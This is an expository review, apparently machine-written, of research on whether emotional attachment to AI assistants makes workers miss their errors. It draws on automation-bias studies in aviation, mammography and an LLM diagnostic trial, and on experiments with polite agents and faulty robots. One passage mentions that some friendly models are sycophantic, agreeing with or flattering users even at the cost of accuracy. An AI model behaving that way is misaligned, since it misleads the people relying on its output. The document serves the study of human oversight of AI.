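# Emotional attachment to AI assistants at work and its effect on error detection

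## What attachment, trust and error detection mean, and how they are measured

Researchers study whether workers who become emotionally attached to an AI assistant catch fewer of its mistakes. Suppose a technical writer has used the same assistant for a year. She has given it a nickname, she thanks it, and she tells colleagues that it "gets" her style. When it drafts an installation guide, she reads the draft quickly, likes it and approves it. A week later, a customer finds that one of the commands is wrong.

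A worker may miss an AI assistant's error because she likes the assistant, because she is tired, or because the error is hard to see. She may also have had a year of good drafts from it and reasonably expect the next one to be good too. Fondness, confidence and habit tend to grow together, and they look much the same from outside. Researchers often measure one and draw conclusions about another, so the terms need careful definition.

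### Liking an assistant, trusting it and relying on it

Rapport is a user's sense of an easy, friendly working relationship with an assistant. *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (2026), a study of human–robot interaction, uses Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's account, which divides rapport into mutual attentiveness, positivity and coordination. Researchers usually measure rapport with a questionnaire right after a conversation. The Connection-Coordination Rapport scale, made for robots, scores warmth between the partners separately from how attentively they coordinate, and both users and outside observers can fill it in. Some rapport questionnaires include items that resemble measures of attachment. One item in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, is "I feel a bond between this virtual agent and myself", but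 a person could agree with it after a ten-minute conversation without forming a lasting attachment.

Friendly design does not guarantee rapport. In *From Small Talk to Rapport*, Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 50 people inspect plastic pipe fittings for about 17 minutes beside a robot arm that chatted while it sorted pipes. The arm told half of them a good deal about itself, using invented experiences, and told the other half little. People rated their coordination with the robot higher when it shared little, and their ratings of connection did not differ significantly. The task involved error detection, since participants had to set aside faulty fittings, but the researchers measured conversation and opinion, not how many faulty fittings people let through.

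Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to a machine, or designing the machine to invite this, for instance by giving it a name or a voice. Warmth is a friendly, caring conversational style, and is distinct from competence. Experimenters can easily make an assistant warm for a short study, but emotional attachment is harder to produce on demand because it is a lasting bond in which the user values the assistant itself and would miss it.

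Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure such bonds in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*. They interviewed 52 people with emotional ties to a chatbot, wrote items based on the interviews, and tested the items on 673 Chinese users. The final 20 items cover emotional realism (the feeling that the connection is genuine), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. People who described their AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23, while those who described it as a friend, partner or family member averaged 4.17. Hours of use are a poor measure of attachment, since scores correlated at only 0.27 with daily interaction time, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. The questionnaire would need adapting for an office because the average respondent was 23 and the romance items suit few working relationships.

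Behaviour can also indicate attachment. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in *All Too Human?*, cite reports that users who felt close to a voice assistant were reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one. Since the two were equally capable, the reluctance mostly reflects how much users valued that particular assistant, plus the effort of switching.

Trust is also an attitude. It can be affective, based on liking and felt goodwill, or cognitive, based on a judgement of competence and reliability. In *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024) built a questionnaire of 27 adjective pairs to measure the two separately. Eighteen pairs, such as unreliable–reliable and incompetent–competent, measure cognitive trust, and nine, such as ignoring–caring and rude–cordial, measure affective trust. Among the 151 people whose answers were used to develop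 the scale, the two kinds of trust correlated at 0.78. People who think an assistant is kind also tend to think it is good at its job, so it is hard to attribute a change in behaviour to either kind of trust alone. The two scales in *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) show a similar split. One includes an item on the percentage of the time the robot was reliable, and the other includes an item on whether the robot's movements made the person uneasy.

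Unlike trust, reliance is a behavior, which here means acting on the assistant's output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that reliance does not rise linearly with trust, since people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong. Research on automation has two older terms for how this can happen. Automation bias is letting a machine's advice replace one's own search for evidence, and complacency is checking a machine less than its real error rate warrants.

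The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, or how often a person's final answer matches the AI's. But this also counts people who would have reached the same answer alone, so researchers often collect an answer before showing the advice and then count how often people switch. With numerical answers, they can compute the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure as a share of the gap between that figure and their first estimate. Someone who first estimates 100, sees the AI's 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5.

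These measures don't fit drafted documents very well, because a user can keep one paragraph and rewrite the next. For these documents, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text survives editing, tracking clicks on sources, and planting errors in controlled studies. Software companies also log the acceptance rate, the share of an assistant's suggestions or requests that the user approves. The rate alone is a poor measure of vigilance, because approving 95% of suggestions is careless if 20% of them are bad but sensible if 2% are.

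Asking people is easier than using any of these methods. *Alignment Debt* (2025) reports whether respondents say they check AI output and how many sources they say they consult. Such answers can be wrong because a user who has stopped checking properly may not have noticed. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, argue more generally in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that self-report measures what people believe about their skill rather than the skill itself.

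### Scoring a review

An experimenter can tell whether a reviewer missed errors only by knowing where the errors are. Suppose the experimenter divides the writer's installation guide into 20 passages and makes sure that exactly 10 contain an error. The writer flags 8 passages, 6 of them correctly.

Her recall, the share of the errors present that she catches, is 6/10 = 0.60. Her precision, the share of her flags that mark real errors, is 6/8 = 0.75. F1 combines the two in a single score:

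F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67

Recall is the most relevant measure of missed errors because it directly reflects the 4 out of 10 that the writer missed. But a test that rewards only recall also rewards flagging passages indiscriminately. F1 only partly corrects this. A reviewer who flags all 20 passages without reading them has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50, which gives an F1 of 0.67, the same as the writer's.

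Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, handles this better. It separates discrimination, or how well the reviewer tells faulty passages from sound ones, from the criterion, or how much evidence she wants before she flags anything. Peh and colleagues apply it to the checking of AI work. The calculation starts from the hit rate H, which is the same as recall, and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of sound passages that the reviewer wrongly flags. The writer flagged 2 of the 10 sound passages, so her FA is 0.20. Then

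d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. For the writer, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so her discrimination d′ is 1.09 and her criterion c is 0.29. A d′ of zero would mean that her flags fell on sound and faulty passages alike. A positive c means that she leans towards accepting.

Now suppose that a year of friendly collaboration has made her worse. The same guide could produce several different results:

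| Reviewer | Errors flagged | Sound passages flagged | Recall | Precision | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writer as first tested | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| More ready to accept | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Poorer discrimination | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Skips half the passages | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

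If she has become more ready to accept, she can still tell good passages from bad nearly as well as before, but she needs stronger evidence before she objects. If she has lost this ability to discriminate, she still flags eight passages, but half of them are fine. Recall falls to 0.40 in both cases, though the remedies would differ. An overly accepting reviewer may need a reminder of the stakes, while a reviewer who cannot see the errors needs more time, better tools or more knowledge of the subject.

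In this analysis, skipping passages can look like reduced perceptiveness and greater leniency. If a reviewer never opens half the passages but treats the rest exactly as before, her d′ falls and her c rises. Identifying skipping as the cause requires a log of which passages she opened.

Small tests also give noisy scores. With ten errors in a document, the difference between catching six and catching four could easily be luck. If a reviewer catches all ten, or none, z is infinite. Peh and colleagues describe a standard correction that adds half a case to each count, and recommend estimating d′ across several tests.

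A lenient criterion, under which a reviewer flags fewer passages, can be correct. In Peh and colleagues' formula, the reviewer should flag a passage when the evidence for an error exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the odds that a passage is sound, multiplied by the ratio of the stakes in a sound passage to the stakes in a faulty one. With equal stakes, the threshold is 1 if half the passages are wrong and 19 if one in twenty is wrong. A person who flags less as her assistant improves may therefore be doing the right thing, so higher acceptance among people who like their assistant is not enough to show overreliance.

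Studies also differ in what they count as a "hit", which matters when comparing their results. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to ten datasets of people receiving AI advice, but it counts following correct advice as a hit, so a negative c means a tendency to accept. When people had already formed a view and the AI disagreed with it, they adopted correct advice only 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43, which is weak discrimination, and show that people leaned towards their own answer. People therefore do not always overaccept AI advice, at least when they commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's.

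### Four routes from rapport to missed errors

Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as an open question whether emotional attachment increases reliance. If rapport does lead people to miss more errors, it could do so in at least four ways, and each should produce a different pattern in the data.

A writer who likes the assistant may come to believe that it makes fewer mistakes than it does. Shang and colleagues have partial evidence for this. They showed 44 people two chatbot conversations, one written to be warmer, and the warmer one raised cognitive trust by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, almost as much as it raised affective trust (0.95). The conversation was about loneliness, though, where sympathy is arguably part of being competent. If this happens at work, people who feel more rapport should give higher figures when asked how often the assistant is right. They should also flag less,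 with d′ roughly steady as long as they still read everything. Showing them the assistant's true error rate should remove most of the effect.

Attachment may reduce the effort a writer spends checking without changing her opinion of the assistant's accuracy. She relaxes and reads the draft the way she would read a friend's email. Evidence of this would be less time spent per page, fewer sources opened and fewer commands run. Recall should fall most for errors that take work to find, such as a wrong version number, and least for obvious ones. Telling her the true error rate would help only if it made her check more carefully.

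A user who thinks of the assistant as a colleague may feel that it shares responsibility for getting the draft right. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses signal detection theory to calculate how much responsibility a person bears when a classification system assists them, and compares this with measured and felt responsibility. That work concerns decision aids, not likeable chatbots, so it offers a way to measure this shift in responsibility more than evidence that it happens. If it does happen, users with more rapport should assign the assistant a larger share of the blame for a missed error, and the gap in recall should shrink when a manager makes one named person answerable for the result.

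*Reluctance to contradict.* The writer sees or half sees the error but lets it go because correcting the assistant feels rude. Akbulut and colleagues point to experiments from the 1990s in which people applied norms of politeness to computers while knowing they were machines. It doesn't follow that people would let a wrong command through to be polite. The distinctive prediction is that people notice more errors than they report to the assistant. They should flag more errors on a private form than in the chat, and word their objections more softly in the chat. In a test that records only what they say to the assistant, the reluctance would look like a higher c.

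A fifth possibility is that the friendly model makes more errors. Some friendly models are also sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes them less accurate. More errors then get past a reviewer whose recall has not changed. Researchers cannot distinguish this from less vigilant checking if they count only the mistakes in finished work.

### An explanation that needs no feelings

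Checking takes time, and most of the time it finds nothing. A sensible person will therefore skip some checks whatever she feels about the assistant. Checking pays only if

chance of an error × chance of finding it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose that one command in twenty is wrong, that the writer would spot a wrong one six times in ten if she tested it, and that each wrong command she misses takes her an hour to apologize for and repair. Testing a command then saves her an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.8 minutes, so she should test it if the test takes one minute but not if it takes five. If she doesn't test, customers will occasionally find mistakes. This calculation counts only her own time, and the customer's lost time matters to it only if someone holds her responsible for it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a fuller version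 of the rule, in which workers can rationally stop checking even without any bias.

Experiments support this view. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes, but reduced it on hard mazes, where checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance. On this view, even cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes the user think before seeing or accepting the AI's answer, works by changing how much effort each option takes. The results show that effort and pay influence overreliance, but feelings may also contribute, since the paper acknowledges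 that trust may matter and the studies did not examine it.

The explanation also accounts for drift over time. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates people who can work alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it, which takes effort. They learn the AI's true quality only when they check; unchecked use gives them a less precise and more favorable impression. A user who has stopped checking is therefore unlikely to find out that she should start again. When the simulated users could also see colleagues accepting answers unchecked, and such use became more attractive as it became more common, the model's overreliance score rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. The simulated users neither like nor dislike the AI, so even in an office where everyone is fond of the assistant and nobody checks it, fondness may not be why they stopped checking.

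Rapport could still affect a reviewer's decision about whether to check, because the four routes mostly change the factors she weighs. A higher estimate of reliability lowers the believed chance of an error. Shifted responsibility reduces the consequences she expects to bear herself, and reluctance to contradict the assistant makes checking more unpleasant. Relaxed attention lowers the chance of finding the error. Suppose two assistants have the same error rate, the same track record and drafts that are equally hard to check, but users like one of them more. If only the ordinary effort and benefits of checking matter, recall should be the same for both, whereas all four routes predict a difference.

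## Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

People miss many of a machine's mistakes even when it has no name, voice or personality. Aviation researchers measured this in the 1990s with warning systems that showed short messages on a screen. Medical researchers have since found similar errors with image-reading software and language models. These studies provide a baseline for claims about attachment, because attachment matters here only if people miss more errors from an assistant they are fond of than from one they are not.

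### Students in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested whether people flying a simulated aircraft make more mistakes when a computer monitors the instruments and advises them what to do. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or when a gauge moved into a red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that displayed a message when it was time to press a button. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

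The aid gave correct prompts for 88 of the 100 events. For six others it showed no message, so students could make an error of omission, which means failing to respond to a problem because the machine did not flag it. For the last six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Following such an instruction is an error of commission.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
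|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid showed no message (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other events (of 88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students working alone missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. All but one followed at least one wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

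Both kinds of error can occur in office work. The technical writer makes an error of commission if she approves a draft that contains a wrong command, and an error of omission if she doesn't notice that the draft leaves out a safety warning. Omissions may be harder to catch, since there is no faulty sentence to look at.

The aid still improved the students' overall scores. Aided students got 94.4% of events right when the aid was right and 47.0% when it was wrong, while unaided students got 83.7% right overall. If those rates held steady, the aid would stop improving scores once it was wrong on about 23 events in 100. So a team can miss many of its assistant's errors and still do better work with it.

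The students underestimated the machine's reliability. It was 94% reliable both at flagging events and at giving correct instructions, but they put these figures at about 81% and 82%. People can therefore miss a great deal without overestimating the assistant's accuracy, which is the first of the four routes from rapport to missed errors.

Handing over responsibility may have contributed to the errors. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and commission (0.66). They answered after the flights, so some may have been rationalizing their behavior. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related explanation from Skitka's team. People tend to put in less effort when they share a task with a group, and they may do the same when a computer acts as a teammate.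 If so, people can hand over responsibility even to a message box, and making an assistant friendly may add little to the effect.

In a follow-up study, Skitka tested 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unflagged events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a co-pilot made no significant difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction or telling students beforehand that they must verify each one. Students who also learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

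Trained pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, yet on a questionnaire afterwards they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking them how they check alerts would therefore have given a misleading picture of what they did.

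A separate study in the same article compared crews who used paper checklists with crews whose equipment automatically sensed the state of the aircraft. A quarter of the paper group shut down an engine, compared with three quarters of the automated group.

*Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) cites the Sriwijaya Air crash of January 2021, which killed 62 people, as an example of automation bias. Indonesia's air transit authority blamed the crash partly on a faulty autothrottle and partly on the pilots' failure to monitor the aircraft manually.

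### The role of attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems, and argued that attention plays a central role in both.

In their account, complacency appears when people do several things at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one. A joystick needs constant attention because the symbol drifts off target as soon as the pilot stops steering. A gauge monitored by a mostly reliable aid can usually wait, so the pilot looks at it less often. She rarely suffers for this because the aid is usually right, but when it fails to flag something, she is looking elsewhere.

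Inattention can also produce errors of commission, since a person who follows an aid's instruction without looking at the gauge cannot see that the two conflict. But a person might also look at the gauge and still follow the aid. Divided attention doesn't explain that choice very well, but deference might, because people can assume that the computer has information they don't.

One result from the flight simulator does not fit easily with a simple version of the attention account. If the aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have steered better, but their steering was not significantly different from the unaided group's. They also found the experiment just as difficult and reported just as much effort. Perhaps they did not direct the spare attention to anything in particular.

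Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not remove complacency. An expert pilot knows what an engine fire looks like on the instruments, but this helps only if she checks them. Long experience with a reliable system may even discourage her from looking. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. However, Skitka's specially trained students made fewer commission errors, which suggests that training can at least reduce it.

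This account makes it harder to attribute a reviewer's weaker checking to fondness for her assistant, because a busy reviewer with no feelings about the assistant would also spend less time on each page and open fewer sources. To separate the effect of attachment from that of workload, researchers need to give attached and unattached reviewers the same workload.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

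Radiologists reading a mammogram have no infallible instrument to check their judgment against. They grade the images on a standard scale, BI-RADS, by how suspicious the findings are. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens to these grades when an AI system appears to suggest the wrong one.

Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms with a suggested category beside them. They believed that the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to give the system credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

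| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The most experienced radiologists had practiced for more than 15 years on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Their experience protected them somewhat, but they still gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the software's suggestion was wrong. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was correct, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on those cases would barely see the difference between them.

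These figures overstate what a hospital should expect. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the study measured responses to supposed AI advice, not the performance of a working product, and its results do not translate directly to practice. The table also compares correct suggestions with wrong ones. Correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists, so part of each drop may reflect losing that help. Without readings of the same images by radiologists working alone, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from being misled.

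The radiologists also had some reason to follow the suggestions. Suppose a radiologist starts with no opinion about the software and sees that its first ten suggestions are right. A standard way to estimate a rate from a short record is to add one success and one failure to the count, which gives an estimated accuracy of 11/12, or about 92%. That is higher than the radiologists' own scores, so deferring in doubtful cases would be reasonable at first. But the software was right on only 70% of the next 40 images. Some radiologists may have relied on a good first impression for too long, which could happen with any assistant that starts well.

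*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

AI help can improve overall accuracy even when automation bias causes some mistakes. Spichak describes a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee MRI scans. AI help raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Mistakes attributed to that bias therefore occurred in less than 2% of all readings, while the total error rate fell by about 9 percentage points.

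### Physicians and a language model

Chatbots give doctors paragraphs of reasoning where older software gave a category or a warning. Hospitals often count on clinicians to catch mistakes in this text. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality cautions that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

A randomized trial in Pakistan tested for automation bias in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional diagnostic resources. Half of the physicians received the model's original recommendations, and the other half received versions in which the researchers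 had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. They did not know which group each participant was in. The group given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group given some flawed recommendations also put the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

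These averages include the three cases that the researchers did not alter. If the two groups did equally well on those, the 14-point gap corresponds to about 28 points on the altered cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been even larger.

The trial had no comparison group without access to AI recommendations, so, like the mammography study, it cannot separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. Its results may apply to newer models even though GPT-4o dates from 2024, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. Better models make fewer mistakes, but physicians still have to notice the ones that remain.

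*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggested diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased output markedly reduced the gains.

ChatGPT, used in the Pakistani trial, has a conversational manner, so it is a less clear example of a machine without a personality than the flight simulator. But both groups received recommendations from the same model, and nothing suggests that one group liked it more. The inserted errors explain the gap between the groups without any difference in how they felt about the model.

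### Separating attachment from ordinary automation bias

A high miss rate alone is no evidence of attachment. Students in the flight simulator missed 41% of the events that a plain message box failed to flag. If office workers using a friendly assistant with a name also missed 41% of the errors that researchers had planted in its drafts, that result wouldn't show that the friendliness was to blame. The tasks are too different for the matching rates themselves to mean much.

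Researchers testing a friendly assistant would also need a group whose assistant makes the same errors and has the same track record but a neutral manner. A group with no assistant would be useful too. If, for example, people missed 3% of errors when working alone, 41% with the neutral assistant and 47% with the friendly one, the automation would account for 38 percentage points and the friendly manner for 6. Without the neutral group, the researchers would see only a 44-point difference and could not separate the effect of friendliness from that of divided attention, habitual approval of prompts or reasonable confidence in a machine that is usually right.

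Even with the neutral group, a difference would show only that the friendly manner mattered. To attribute it to emotional attachment, the researchers would also have to measure the workers' attachment.

Small effects also take large studies to detect. If each person reviews a single planted error, a study would need about 1,070 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 41% and 47% at the conventional 5% significance level. Planting several errors per person would lower that number. But a study with a few dozen participants could easily miss an effect this small, so finding no difference between friendly and neutral assistants would not show that friendliness is harmless.

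## Polite machines, humanlike agents and faulty robots

Students in the flight simulator followed most of the message box's wrong instructions, even though it had no social features. Other researchers have tested machines that invite a social response, such as polite or rude alerts, advisers with a face and a voice, and robots that lead people around a building. If a machine's sociability makes people check its advice less, they should accept more wrong advice from the more sociable of two equally fallible machines. Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, so they test social design more than emotional attachment.

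### Polite and rude automation

Automation etiquette is the set of social conventions people expect a machine to follow when it communicates with them. *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* (Guyton, 2021) summarizes a 2004 experiment by Parasuraman and Miller that tested its effects. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, used a simulated aircraft alerting system that was either polite or rude and was right either 60% or 80% of the time. They trusted the polite system more and performed better with it. They did nearly as well with the polite system when it was right 60% of the time as with the rude one when it was right 80% of the time.

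Politeness therefore almost made up for a 20-point deficit in reliability, at least in performance. It also raised trust, but Guyton does not report whether it raised trust enough to cancel the same deficit. The result does not support the idea that politeness makes people careless. If politeness had that effect, the polite system that was wrong four times in ten should have done the most damage, yet people did better with it than politeness alone would seem to explain.

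The polite system may have helped because it was less distracting, whether or not anyone liked it. In this line of research, etiquette includes not making heavy demands on the operator's attention, and an aid that interrupts is both rude and bad for concentration. The study also had only sixteen participants, which is a very small sample.

Guyton ran a larger test with a plainer machine and analyzed data from 204 students. They had ten seconds to find the closest taxi and customer on a map or, in a task meant to feel more serious, the closest friendly and enemy military units. An aid listed the possible pairs, either unsorted or ranked from best to worst. It was right 80% of the time in half the blocks of trials and 60% in the others. After each answer, the polite aid praised or consoled the student, while the rude aid gave curt confirmations and messages such as "you are wrong, you cost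 the company the fare".

| | Polite feedback | Rude feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, taxi task | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Correct answers, military task | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers with the ranked list, both tasks | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| Self-reported reliance on the ranked list (10–100) | 53.0 | 59.8 |
| Confidence in managing without the aid (10–100) | 66.7 | 62.8 |

Rude feedback was associated with better scores in the taxi task and more reliance on the ranked list, but total trust scores did not differ. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), the published version of the study, concludes that bad etiquette can increase automation bias. Students were less confident that they could manage alone after rude feedback, which may be why they relied on the aid. Guyton also suggests that the rude messages kept them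 "on their toes".

Relying more on the ranked list was not necessarily a mistake. A student who always chose the top pair would have been right 70% of the time, the average of the 80% and 60% blocks. Neither group did much better than that, so the results give little evidence that either was good at spotting the aid's errors.

The differences in this study are small and may be less certain than they look, because Guyton's analysis appears to treat each student's four blocks of trials as four different people's. This makes chance differences more likely to seem significant. The rudeness was also aimed at the student's own performance. An office assistant that scolded its user after every decision would be unusual, so the result is more relevant to harsh feedback than to assistants that give advice in a cool tone.

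The two experiments suggest opposite conclusions about vigilance. Overall accuracy cannot show which is right, because a person's score can rise when she catches more of the aid's mistakes or when she makes better use of its correct answers.

### When trust falls more slowly

People's trust in a machine usually drops as it makes mistakes. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) tested whether it drops more slowly when the machine seems human. In three experiments, a computer, an avatar or a human agent gave people advice that gradually became less reliable. People lost less trust in the more humanlike agents, especially when the people were more uncertain. The differences between agents largely disappeared when the agents tried to repair trust in a humanlike way.

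Slower loss of trust could hide a fault by delaying when a user starts to check. Suppose the technical writer believes her assistant gets 95% of passages right, but a software update has cut the true figure to 70%. She reads closely only when her estimate is below 80%. If the gap between her estimate and the true figure shrinks by a tenth each day, her estimate falls below 80% after nine days. If the gap shrinks by a twentieth each day, this takes 18 days. At ten passages a day, the assistant makes about 27 errors before she starts to read closely in the first case and about 54 in the second.

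The real delay could be longer, because a writer who is not reading closely notices few of the errors that would change her mind. A gradual decline is especially easy to miss, since no day looks much worse than the one before.

But trust should sometimes fall slowly. A user who abandons an assistant over one mistake after hundreds of correct answers has overreacted. Slow loss of trust is harmful only when the assistant's performance has worsened and the user's estimate of it hasn't caught up. Also, De Visser and colleagues' finding concerns trust, and a person can report high trust in an agent but reject its bad advice.

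The effect has been hard to reproduce. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* describes a replication in which 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. They guessed alone, saw a recommendation, rated their trust and gave a final answer. The recommendations came from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and their accuracy fell in steps from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently for different agents, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. Perhaps the original effect depends on the task. A humanlike appearance might also raise expectations, so a mistake could reduce trust in the agent more, not less.

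### Following a faulty robot

The best-known study of misplaced trust in robots is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, which Paul Robinette and colleagues presented in 2016. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how 42 volunteers, mostly college students, followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room while a hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter announced that it had broken down.

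The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. They all followed its directions, no matter how badly it had performed earlier. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

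This is strong evidence that an earlier fault may not make people cautious later, but much weaker evidence about social feeling. The volunteers had known the robot for only a few minutes, and the researchers suggest that it had become an "authority figure" in an emergency. Someone facing smoke might also reasonably think that an emergency robot knows which exit is safe, even if it got lost on the way to a meeting. A lit arrow pointing the same way might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not include one.

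A later paper from this line of research, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), lists the robot's anthropomorphism among the factors whose effects on evacuees are still speculative. In a simulation described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), people could follow a robot or groups of people running towards a different exit, and most followed the crowd. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, the Georgia Tech team had found that people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

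In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had people interact with a home companion robot that either worked correctly or made mistakes. The robot then made unusual requests. Its mistakes made people think it less reliable and trustworthy but had little effect on whether they did what it asked. The type of request mattered more, including whether its effects could be undone.

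So people can know that a machine is faulty and comply anyway. A questionnaire about trust would have missed this. Complying with an odd request is different from overlooking an error, though, because the person may notice that the request is odd and go along out of politeness, or because she assumes that the experimenter wants her to. This resembles the reluctance to contradict that could lead a writer to let a wrong command through. But the experiment compared a working robot with a faulty one, not a likable robot with an unlikable one, so it does not show that liking a robot causes compliance.

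### Soldiers attached to their robots

Bomb-disposal teams have much longer relationships with their machines. For her doctoral research at the University of Washington, completed in 2013, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they used. Some had named their robots, and they described frustration, anger and sadness at losing one. They said these feelings did not affect how they did their jobs.

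Carpenter worried that an attached operator might hesitate to send a robot into danger. The interviews do not show that anyone hesitated, but they do not rule it out, because people can misjudge their own behavior, as the pilots who responded to the false fire alert did.

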